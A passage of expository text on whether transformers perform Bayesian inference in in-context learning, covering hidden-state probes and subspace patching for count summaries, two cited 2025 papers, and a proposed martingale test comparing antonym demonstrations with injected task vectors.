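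They also looked for that summary in the hidden states. A linear decoder recovered the number of ones and the total number of observations almost perfectly, although the total is just the length of the sequence. More convincingly, they moved a small learned subspace between prompts with different counts, which restored 85–88% of the difference in the model's output scores. Random subspaces had almost no effect. In this simple task, the hidden state seems to contain counts that the model uses, which is close to the sufficient-summary form of the latent-concept reading.

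Word tasks such as antonyms have no known posterior to compare a model's predictions with. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that without one, natural-language tests can't separate Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats Bayesian behaviour as an approximation and tries to improve it by varying the order of the examples and filtering out continuations that don't fit.

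Researchers can test the martingale property without knowing the posterior, however. They could give a model four antonym pairs, let it write several more, and check whether the probability of "cold" after "hot" stays the same on average. They could then repeat the test with an injected vector in place of the four pairs. If the predictions were stable with the demonstrations but drifted with the vector, the vector would lack something the demonstrations provide.
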